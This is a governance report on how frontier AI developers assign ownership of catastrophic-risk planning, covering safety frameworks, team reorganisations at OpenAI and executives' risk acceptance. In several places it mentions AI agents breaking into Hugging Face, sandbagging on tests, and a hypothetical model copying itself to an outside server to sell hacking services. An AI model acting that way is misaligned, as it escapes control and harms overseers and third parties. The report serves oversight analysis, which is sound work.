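# Who inside an AI developer owns planning for low-probability catastrophic scenarios

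## What it means to own a catastrophic scenario

Frontier AI developers, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, many have published policies on how they intend to keep their models from contributing to disasters, such as a small group building a biological weapon with a model's help, or a developer losing control of a model. Risk managers call such events tail risks, meaning they are unlikely in any one year but extremely damaging if they happen.

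Preparing for such events is awkward work to assign. Suppose a scenario has a one-in-two-hundred chance of happening each year. A manager who takes charge of preparing for it for ten years has about a 95% chance of never seeing it happen, and will have spent the company's money with nothing visible to show for it. Ordinary business pressure will not lead anyone to take on that job, so the company has to assign it to somebody.

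### How large a catastrophe has to be

In this report, a catastrophic scenario is a specific course of events that ends in mass death or in damage of roughly a billion dollars or more. The damage figure comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

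Size is only half of the statutory test. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A market crash that began with thousands of traders taking the same bad advice from a model would not count, whatever it cost.

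OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, uses nearly the same numbers, "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in property damage or losses from one incident. Unlike California's threshold, OpenAI's does not count serious injuries, so an incident that seriously injured 200 people, killed nobody and did little damage would meet only California's. The difference probably matters less than it seems, because OpenAI gives its figure as one example of severe harm and commits in the same document to managing catastrophic risk as California's statute defines it.

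The companies' own definitions require far greater harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no number. It uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, citing existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. Anthropic addresses the statutory definition in separate compliance documents.

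These differences affect who owns a scenario. A cyberattack that killed 300 hospital patients would count as a catastrophe under California law but fall well short of the harm for which OpenAI built its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's legal department manages updates to the governance framework, while the Safety Advisory Group, a staff group that reviews evidence about severe risks and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, oversees the Preparedness Framework. A mid-sized scenario may therefore get its closest attention from people whose main concern is compliance.

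### The risk owner

ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, is the most widely used general guidance on managing risk. Its companion vocabulary, which India has adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". Under this definition, an engineer who will be blamed for a disaster but cannot delay a launch doesn't own the risk, because they lack authority, and neither does an executive who can delay the launch but will never have to explain the decision, because they lack accountability.

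Being responsible for work differs from being accountable for its result. A security engineer who encrypts a file is responsible for the encryption, while the executive who must answer if someone steals the file is accountable. eSSIF-Lab's *Risk Owner*, a definition from a European digital-identity project, states that an owner may have others carry out the tasks but keeps the ownership and its consequences.

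The ISO wording allows the owner of a risk to be an "entity" as well as a person. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the research organisation SaferAI, is stricter and calls for one named individual for each risk. OpenAI's published allocation follows the looser reading. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European code, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how OpenAI decides on deployments. That is enough for a regulator who needs to know which company to fine, but an employee who notices something alarming on a Sunday night needs a person to call.

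The ISO vocabulary defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and eSSIF-Lab concludes that whoever owns an objective owns the risks attached to it. This works well for a head of sales with a revenue target, but most victims of a pandemic are outside the company, and no department's annual targets include preventing one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) instead uses ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard that treats risk as the probability and severity of harm to people. That definition suits catastrophes better, but the company still has to make preventing a given harm one of its objectives and assign that objective to someone.

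### Six jobs inside one word

"Who owns this scenario?" is really several questions, since ownership breaks down into six jobs.

| Job | What the holder does | What the company should have afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting | Finds the scenario and describes how it would unfold | A written account, specific enough to test |
| Planning | Chooses safeguards, warning signs and first steps | A plan with names and dates |
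| Paying | Commits staff, computing power and money | A budget |
| Accepting | Decides whether to go ahead with the risk that remains | A decision with reasons and a signature |
| Responding | Takes charge when the scenario begins | Containment, and a record of what happened |
| Checking | Tests whether the other five jobs were done | Findings that reach someone able to act on them |

Risk acceptance is a decision, by someone entitled to make it, to go ahead despite a stated residual risk, which is the risk left after safeguards are in place. ISO defines it as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". If a launch goes ahead because nobody raised the question, the company carries the risk but no one has accepted it. The Bureau of Indian Standards text adds that accepted risks stay subject to monitoring and review, so the decision is never quite final. It also notes that residual risk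 can include risk nobody has identified, so whoever signs also takes on whatever the people looking for risks missed.

Other industries give the person who signs off on a risk a numerical limit to compare it against. Campos and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which tolerates less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or roughly one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. In early 2025 they found no AI developer that had explicitly set a tolerance of this kind, so it matters a great deal who judges whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls its decision about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold a "holistic judgment", and commits to writing down why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what might make that reasoning fail.

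Responsibility for a catastrophic scenario can be divided among several people, as it is for the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. A thief with a copy can run the model on other machines, remove its safeguards and use it, for instance, to help design a pathogen. Under Anthropic's policy, staff experts assess such a threat and draft the Risk Report, a recurring public report on catastrophic risks from the company's models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for implementing the policy, approve the report and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The same officer oversees whether the work gets sufficient resources, which is not quite the same as controlling a budget. Anthropic reviews its own implementation, and about once a year it commissions an outside review of whether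 staff followed the procedures, but not of whether the procedures produced a safe outcome.

If an intruder is already copying files, the problem passes to people with different training. OpenAI keeps one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents, and a theft of model weights could plausibly fall under either. Judging the whole course of events takes both security engineers, who know how a thief would get in, and biologists, who know what the thief could then do with the model.

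Dividing the work like this is sensible because people who designed a safeguard are poor judges of whether it works. The risk owner need not do any of the six jobs, but should be able to name who does each one. The checker should be someone the owner cannot overrule or dismiss, because otherwise the check is weak.

### Safety frameworks, enterprise risk management and the three lines

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. Most of these policies work by thresholds: the company describes a dangerous capability in advance, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards if a model turns out to have it. In the OpenAI framework, for example, a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats has reached the "High" threshold, and the company must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing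 it. At the "Critical" threshold OpenAI undertakes to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them contained capability thresholds. All twelve contained something on accountability, but METR counted any stated intention to set up internal or external oversight, a much lower bar than naming an owner. Legislators have since drawn on these voluntary documents for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research centre. The policies also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026. In August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported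 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its Astra model had come close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. (Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents had broken into the month before.)

Enterprise risk management starts from the company instead of the model. It lists, assigns, limits and reports all of a company's major risks through one system, so a lawsuit, a data-centre fire and the misuse of a model for weapons all appear on the same list, called the risk register. Campos and colleagues suggest that each entry should record the owner, the level of risk before and after safeguards, the measurements that would show the risk rising, the state of the safeguards, and a plan with deadlines and resources. An entry for stolen weights might name the head of security, track attempted intrusions, and state how secure the weights must be before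 the company trains a more capable model. A major advantage of the register is that, unlike a safety framework, it has an owner column, so everyone who reads it can see when a risk has no owner.

Banks have long used the three lines model to divide the work of managing risk. The first line runs the business and manages the risks it creates. The second line, made up of risk specialists, monitors and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, examines both and reports to the board, so the managers it examines cannot suppress its findings. In the case of the stolen weights, the first line is the engineers and executives who build, store and deploy the model. The second is a central risk team that challenges their estimate of the danger, and the third is an auditor who tests whether the access controls exist. In the scheme that Campos and colleagues recommend, the chief risk officer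 is not a risk owner. The officer is responsible for the risk management process and advises the executives who make the decisions. If the officer also made those decisions, there would be no separate decision-maker to challenge.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

Outside researchers study these arrangements through published policies, risk assessments, securities filings, job advertisements and press reports. Companies generally don't publish their risk registers, internal group charters or safety budgets, so there is fairly good public evidence about who makes decisions but very little about who provides the funding.

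The published policies deserve some weight, if only because California law forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. But the same law lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It also exempts some of the most informative material from public-records requests, including reports of critical safety incidents and risk assessments of models that a company uses internally. Anthropic promises to show each final, unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees and to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version. OpenAI has outlined its two incident plans but published neither.

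Even a complete policy shows only how a company intended to organise itself when the policy was published. The company may have assigned owners internally whom the policy doesn't name, and an owner it does name may have no staff. Reorganisations are even harder for outsiders to follow. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, and then added OpenAI's reply, which disputed the report and said the team still existed. Three months earlier, OpenAI had listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to its governance framework, but that listing doesn't show which account of the team is correct.

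## The teams that identify scenarios and plan for them

At a large AI developer, four kinds of teams do most of the work of foreseeing and preparing for catastrophes. Safety and evaluation teams study what models can do, security teams protect the company's systems, misuse teams watch how customers use its products, and policy and legal teams deal with governments.

Companies divide this work among teams differently. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a news item from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, cites Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee. He listed a safety systems team for guardrails and evaluations, a preparedness team, an alignment team that helps train models to follow human values, a model policy team that writes the rules for models' behaviour, and further teams for investigations. The list covers both everyday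 harms and catastrophes, so the headcount of about 200 doesn't show how many people work on catastrophes.

| Team | What it receives | What it produces | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and evaluation | New models, test results, advice from weapons and security experts | Threat models, capability tests, targets for safeguards | Dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure |
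| Security | Access logs, intrusion alerts, warnings about employees | Access controls, practice attacks, protection for model weights | Some of the most capable insiders |
| Misuse and safeguards | Customers' requests and models' answers | Filters, monitoring, fixes for loopholes | Models running outside the company's products |
| Policy and legal | Laws, regulators' questions, other teams' findings | Compliance documents, answers to investigators | Harms that no law covers |

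### Safety and evaluation teams

A safety team usually starts from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a harm could happen. For a home-made pathogen, the steps might be obtaining the organism, growing it and spreading it. The team asks experts where an attacker would normally get stuck, and tests whether an AI model's help would get the attacker past that point. If it would, the AI model has crossed a capability threshold.

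According to OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, a job advertisement online in July 2026, the Preparedness team predicts what models will be able to do, sets targets for safeguards, and works with other staff to meet them. The people who understand a threat best therefore decide how strong the protection should be, but depend on colleagues elsewhere to build much of it. In another version of the advertisement, OpenAI told applicants that the threat modeler would "own" its whole approach to identifying and modelling risks, which does not include responsibility for the safeguards.

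A safety team tracks only some of the things that could go wrong. The Decoder, a German AI news site, reported that OpenAI's 2025 framework separates tracked categories (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement) from research categories, which the company understands less well. Research categories include a model copying itself to other machines and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests for these, so a model could have copied itself without crossing any threshold. The 2023 version of the framework had also tracked persuasion, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism. Once persuasion was no longer tracked, some other team would have to plan for a campaign of mass manipulation.

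Tests can miss a danger even when a developer has already identified it. Anthropic (2023) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in an October 2024 entry it admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. One is best-of-N, in which testers collect many answers and keep the best. Suppose a model solves a hard laboratory problem one time in ten. A tester who asks once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who asks 20 times has about an 88% chance of getting at least one correct answer. Anthropic judged that it probably hadn't underestimated its models by much, and began tracking the gaps.

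The tests have also become harder to interpret as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. When evaluators give executives an opinion as well as measurements, it matters more who the evaluators work for.

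### Security teams

Security staff plan for theft by outsiders and employees. For example, under the controls that Anthropic described in 2024 for its more dangerous models, an employee who needs access to model weights must give a reason, get a colleague's approval and use a physical security key, and the access then expires. Staff also plant fake weights that set off an alarm if anyone touches them. Outside specialists stage attacks on the company, with some playing the part of a disloyal employee. Anthropic also planned an Executive Risk Council, sponsored by the company's leadership, to oversee its security programmes.

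No security team can defend against everyone, so a developer has to decide which attackers its security standard excludes. Anthropic's standard for models past certain thresholds had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but in May 2025 the company widened the exclusion to cover all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, such as an engineer blackmailed by a foreign intelligence service into copying the weights. Anthropic may well have worked on this threat anyway, since its plans included an insider-threat programme, but the standard no longer required its defences to be good enough to stop such insiders. The exclusion shows how a scenario can leave a team's formal remit, but it isn't a guide to Anthropic's current defences, because the company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

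### Misuse and safeguards teams

These teams deal with customers who try to use a model for harm. Anthropic's 2024 plan has four layers. First, the company decides how much access each kind of customer gets. Second, classifiers, which are AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, screen requests and answers as they appear. Third, in a slower check, a simpler model that uses little compute scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model. Fourth, when somebody finds a jailbreak, which is a way of wording a request that gets around the restrictions, staff patch it and retrain the classifiers.

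These safeguards work only on conversations that pass through the company's own products, so they can't stop someone who has stolen the weights from misusing the model. A developer's own researchers also often run models without them, because finding out what a model can do at its worst requires a version that doesn't refuse. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company puts safeguards on its public models but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" during experiments and training. If that is right, a model has the fewest restrictions when staff know least about it, and the team with the most experience monitoring models is assigned to customer use.

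### Policy and legal teams

Policy and legal staff turn other teams' work into documents that governments will accept. For example, OpenAI (2026) said its Frontier Governance Framework applied the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework, which also includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. This compliance work gives lawyers good reason to check that someone is assigned to each legal duty, but much less reason to ask about a scenario that no statute mentions.

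Lawyers also defend the company after something goes wrong, which can make it harder to learn from the incident. The California Attorney General alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI answered subpoenas about its loss-of-control incidents with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Any company facing a claim for damages has an incentive to write down and release as little as possible, but the people planning for the next incident need a full account of what happened.

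Some policy teams work on questions well beyond current law. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team worked on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. OpenAI closed the team in October 2024, in one of several reorganisations that changed who planned for catastrophes.

### OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2025

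OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. The company stopped looking for a successor and divided the work among three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a short item based on reporting by *The Information*. Safety Systems would handle the safe deployment of models, Superalignment would work on keeping AI that surpasses humans in line with human intentions, and Preparedness would assess the company's models for danger. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, set up the Preparedness team that year.

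OpenAI's Superalignment team was the first to close. OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power, but Obsolete cites reporting by *Fortune* that the team never received that much. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and the company folded the team into its broader research (Fortune, 2024). Leike wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". That August, former employee Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He described people "individually giving up" rather than leaving in a coordinated way.

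In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry to a job on AI reasoning, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. The company did not publicly announce the move. One former senior employee later told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If so, moving him removed most of the safety staff's influence. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the Preparedness team, and Tejal Patwardhan ran it day to day.

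Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned that October, and OpenAI absorbed the AGI Readiness team into other departments. Brundage cited limits on what he could publish as one reason, and wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. Kolter said at the Musk trial that other teams were continuing some of the research from both Superalignment and AGI Readiness. This is plausible, since many of the researchers stayed, but it leaves unclear which team took on which question.

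A month before Brundage left, OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. It lasted until February 2026, when the company moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. A spokesperson attributed the change to routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. Platformer describes the team's job as promoting OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Superalignment had a different job, working out how to control very capable models, although some news reports call Mission Alignment its successor.

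Meanwhile Preparedness had lost another leader, Candela, who announced on LinkedIn in April 2025 that about three weeks earlier he had become an intern on a team building healthcare applications. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and had spread preparedness work across several teams dealing with capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. So OpenAI had already tried distributing the work more than a year before the dispute of summer 2026. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so fragmented that they "could never really tell what we had promised" or who was working on it.

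### The Head of Preparedness

OpenAI had no permanent head of preparedness for most of 2025. On 27 December its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company was hiring one. The job paid $555,000 a year plus equity (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*). Altman warned that it would be stressful, and mentioned cyberattacks, biological capabilities and systems that can improve themselves. He also mentioned users' mental health, which is a serious problem for the company but a very different kind of risk from a pandemic.

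OpenAI's job advertisement *Head of Preparedness* assigned the company's preparedness strategy "end-to-end" to the person hired, who would build capability evaluations, establish threat models, and build and coordinate safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) adds that the duties included setting risk thresholds and deciding when a model needed more safeguards or limits on its release.

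"End-to-end" overstated the post's scope, because the Head of Preparedness identified scenarios and planned for them, but other people made the launch decisions that those conclusions informed. OpenAI wanted someone who could "align diverse stakeholders around safety decisions" and balance scientific depth against tight schedules, which suggests that the job depended on persuasion. The post also sat within the Safety Systems team, below that team's head. The Head of Preparedness came close to having the accountability in ISO's definition of a risk owner, but had less authority than the definition requires.

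Still, the advertised post was an improvement on the previous arrangement, because an employee worried about a scenario that fitted no existing programme would again have one person to go to. OpenAI filled the post in February 2026 by hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI reorganised again about five months after Scandinaro started the job. In July 2026 Zeff, a reporter at *Wired*, described a memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, replaced him on an interim basis and reported to Glaese. Agarwal left the same month, according to Axios'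 *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

In August, the *Financial Times* published its disputed report that the Preparedness team had been closed at the end of July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which is based on that report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological risk and cyberattacks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and Scandinaro was staying on to study AI that improves itself. OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, called the change streamlining.

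OpenAI denied the central claim, with a spokesperson telling The Next Web on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety". The Next Web added the denial to the top of its article and acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. It also noted that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

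| Point | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Whether the Preparedness team still exists | Disputed. The *Financial Times* reported its closure and OpenAI denies it |
| Whether separate people lead on biological and cyber risk | Agreed |
| Whether those leads report to Saachi Jain | OpenAI says so, and had not named her in this role before |
| Whether the leads sit inside other teams | Reported by the *Financial Times*. OpenAI's statement doesn't address it |
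| Who the leads are | OpenAI's statement gives no names |
| Whether anyone has replaced Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness | OpenAI's statement mentions no such person |

Both accounts could be largely true. If a company keeps a team's name, framework and regular meetings but assigns its members to different managers, an insider could reasonably say the team was disbanded and a spokesperson could reasonably deny it. The loss of a full-time head probably matters more than whether "disbanded" is the right word. The Head of Preparedness used to work full time on severe risks and saw every category of them. If OpenAI's description is complete, the most junior person who now sees every category is Jain, who also runs the rest of safety systems, including guardrails and evaluations for every launch.

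David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, also resigned that autumn and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", that the rush between launches left too little room for care, and that the problem was the culture rather than a missing rule. He repeated the complaint on American public radio in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. In its complaint, California also blames an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Neither criticism establishes whether the Preparedness team exists, but both suggest that its existence might not have been decisive.

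### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team tests models for dangerous abilities, the Safeguards team deals with misuse, and alignment researchers study whether models might pursue aims of their own. In 2025, the Frontier Red Team was part of the company's policy division, so the people measuring some of the worst dangers didn't report to the managers training the models. In 2024, Google DeepMind had its dangerous-capability testers, a group called Frontier Safety, in the same team as its alignment researchers. Either company may have reorganised since.

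Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required it to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with detailed goals for its safety work. In April the company announced that it had met two of them. It had launched a set of ambitious research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. Publishing the goals lets outsiders check Anthropic's progress, although they have to take its word that it finished the internal report. In May the company revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the threat model more closely. Evidently somebody at Anthropic was comparing the tests with the scenario they were supposed to represent, and had enough influence to get the policy changed.

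Anthropic has lost safety leaders too. ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* reported that researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI resigned within a week of each other in February 2026, and one of them had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. OpenAI's turnover is much better documented, partly because reporters have followed it closely, so it is hard to compare the two companies fairly.

### One central team or specialists inside development

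In his memo, Chen argued for putting safety staff closer to the people who build models. He wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever. In a statement to *Wired*, he added that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. A biologist who works with the developers can see a worrying ability emerge during training and suggest leaving certain data out of the next model. One on a separate team may first see the model when it is finished and the launch date is set, when they can only add filters or ask for a delay.

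Central teams can also be easy to ignore. The Next Web points out that a central risk function can become a place where warnings go "to be filed rather than acted on", because the people writing the assessments are not those closest to the models. It adds that many security organisations have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason and consider the change an improvement.

These arguments are strongest for a danger that fits inside one subject, but many catastrophic scenarios span several. Suppose a model that is helping to design its successor finds a flaw in the company's network, uses it to copy itself to an outside server, and then sells hacking services to pay for the machines. The self-improvement lead could regard this as a cyber problem, and the cyber lead might leave it to security, whose staff are looking for human thieves. Three subject leads have three shared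 boundaries to watch, and adding security, safeguards and legal makes six groups with 15 boundaries. Embedding specialists makes it easier for each of them to coordinate with developers but harder for them to coordinate with one another, so Chen's point about coordination also supports a central team.

Independence is the other argument for a central team. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) cites critics of the July merger who say that a safety team within research has less power to delay or block a product. If the person who sets a specialist's pay and promotion is also responsible for releasing the model on time, asking for another month of testing can hurt the specialist's career, so they will ask less often, even if nobody tells them to keep quiet. But a separate team isn't automatically independent. OpenAI's Preparedness team had its own name and head,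 and the company still replaced that head whenever it chose.

OpenAI has tried both spreading preparedness work across teams and giving it a dedicated team. It spread the work out in spring 2025, but by December it was advertising for one person to own the strategy, which suggests that its managers thought something was missing. In July 2026, the company had a Preparedness team with a full-time head, but this did not prevent its agents from breaking into Hugging Face. In August, after the team's reported closure, OpenAI slowed work on a model because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Some part of the company could therefore still hold a model back, although OpenAI had not said who made that decision. Nobody can isolate the effect of how the work was organised, because there have been so few events and because leaders, models and deadlines were all changing at once.

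A company can combine arrangements by having specialists work alongside developers every day while a small central group decides their pay, sets the minimum standard for their tests and keeps the full list of scenarios, including those that belong to no specialist. The structure OpenAI described in August is fairly close to this on paper, because the subject leads report to a head of safety and not to product managers. Its two weaknesses are that Jain reports to an executive who is also responsible for research, and that OpenAI has not said who keeps the list. The second is easier to fix, because it would take one named person, a few staff, and a rule that any scenario without an owner belongs to that person until somebody else accepts it.

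## The executives who decide what risk to accept

However a developer arranges its safety teams, they make a recommendation, and someone more senior decides whether to go ahead with a model despite the remaining risk. At Anthropic, two people make that decision together. At OpenAI, the chief executive or anyone the chief executive picks makes it. Google DeepMind has given it to internal councils.

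### Anthropic's two approvers

Anthropic bases its decisions on the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, each report goes through four stages:

1. Experts on the staff assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other employees criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Trusted outsiders usually comment as well.
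3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report alongside the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and deploying models.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

For each threat, the experts have to describe the risk left after safeguards. The report must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and if so why. Approving the report therefore means accepting a stated residual risk, with written reasons, although Anthropic sets no numerical limit. The criticism is attached to the report, so directors and trustees can see whether the company's own staff objected, though ordinarily only after the two executives have decided.

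The exception concerns marginal risk, meaning the danger a company adds to what other developers' models already create. If Anthropic's experts concluded that a new model could help a skilled team build a weapon, but a rival already sold one that was just as helpful, Anthropic could argue that its own release would make little difference. That may be true, but every other company can use the same argument once one has behaved recklessly. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. When the company judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must also compare its safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

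Anthropic doesn't specify who judges whether an argument has played a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so the officer probably makes that judgment, which determines whether the board and the trust get a vote.

The policy gives the officer six duties:

- proposing changes to the policy when needed;
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the risk assessments;
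- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
- overseeing how staff carry out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources;
- receiving and dealing with reports that somebody may have broken the policy;
- making judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

This is much more authority than OpenAI advertised for its Head of Preparedness. It also concentrates power in one person, who helps write the rules, interprets them, applies them and hears complaints about them. As a check, Anthropic requires board approval for changes to the policy. An employee who suspects a violation can go to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer, and a complaint about the officer can go directly to a board member. The board also gets a quarterly update on all such complaints.

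The policy doesn't name the officer. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, was taking over the post. A senior founder is harder for a chief executive to ignore than a mid-level compliance manager. But a chief science officer has a strong interest in the company's research moving quickly.

The policy most naturally reads as requiring both signatures, so either person could block a report by refusing to sign. But it has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, and it doesn't specify who can dismiss the officer. If the chief executive could replace the officer at will, the officer's veto would be much weaker than the policy's wording suggests.

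Another gap arises because Anthropic releases models more often than it writes Risk Reports. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, and the officer must approve relevant deployment decisions. But the policy requires the four-stage process, and the board and trust's vote on marginal risk, only for the Risk Report. For some models used only inside the company, the next Risk Report must explain how the company made the deployment decision and whether it still looks reasonable, but employees may have been using the model for months by then.

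### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI separates advisers from decision-makers more sharply. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, and the company's leadership decides. The Preparedness Framework defines leadership for this purpose as the chief executive "or a person designated by them".

The group first receives a Capabilities Report, which contains the results of automated tests on a new model. It can then decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study or a test by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, in which staff describe how this launch could cause severe harm, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the risk that remains.

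At that point the group may:

- recommend deployment, because it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient;
- ask for more evidence on whether the safeguards work;
- find the safeguards insufficient, and recommend stronger ones or a different kind of launch.

A different kind of launch might mean offering the model only to customers whose identity OpenAI has checked. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. Product managers are more likely to listen to such recommendations, but the request also puts pressure on the group to avoid recommending the most disruptive option, delaying the launch.

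The group mostly advises, but it also approves the threat models and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. It can therefore insist that a model be assessed, but it can't make the launch wait for a good result.

The leadership may reject the group's recommendation or decide without hearing from the group at all. OpenAI says the group can't "filibuster" a decision by delaying its advice. The leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decision when one is needed. The chair could therefore send the leadership a recommendation that most members oppose. The board may reverse the leadership's decision or order a different course.

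OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, which should leave a partial record of any disagreement. Employees can ask for a summary, with limits for highly sensitive information. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also promises to justify in writing why it accepts the remaining risk, and the group's recommendations inform that justification. The company promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but not whether the group agreed, so an outsider reading about a launch can't tell a unanimous recommendation from one that the chief executive overruled.

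The no-filibuster rule makes sense in an emergency. If a model starts behaving dangerously overnight, the chief executive shouldn't have to wait for the group's advice before shutting it down. But the rule also applies to launches, where waiting a few days for advice is rarely harmful. OpenAI could let its leadership stop work without the group's advice and still require that advice before a release.

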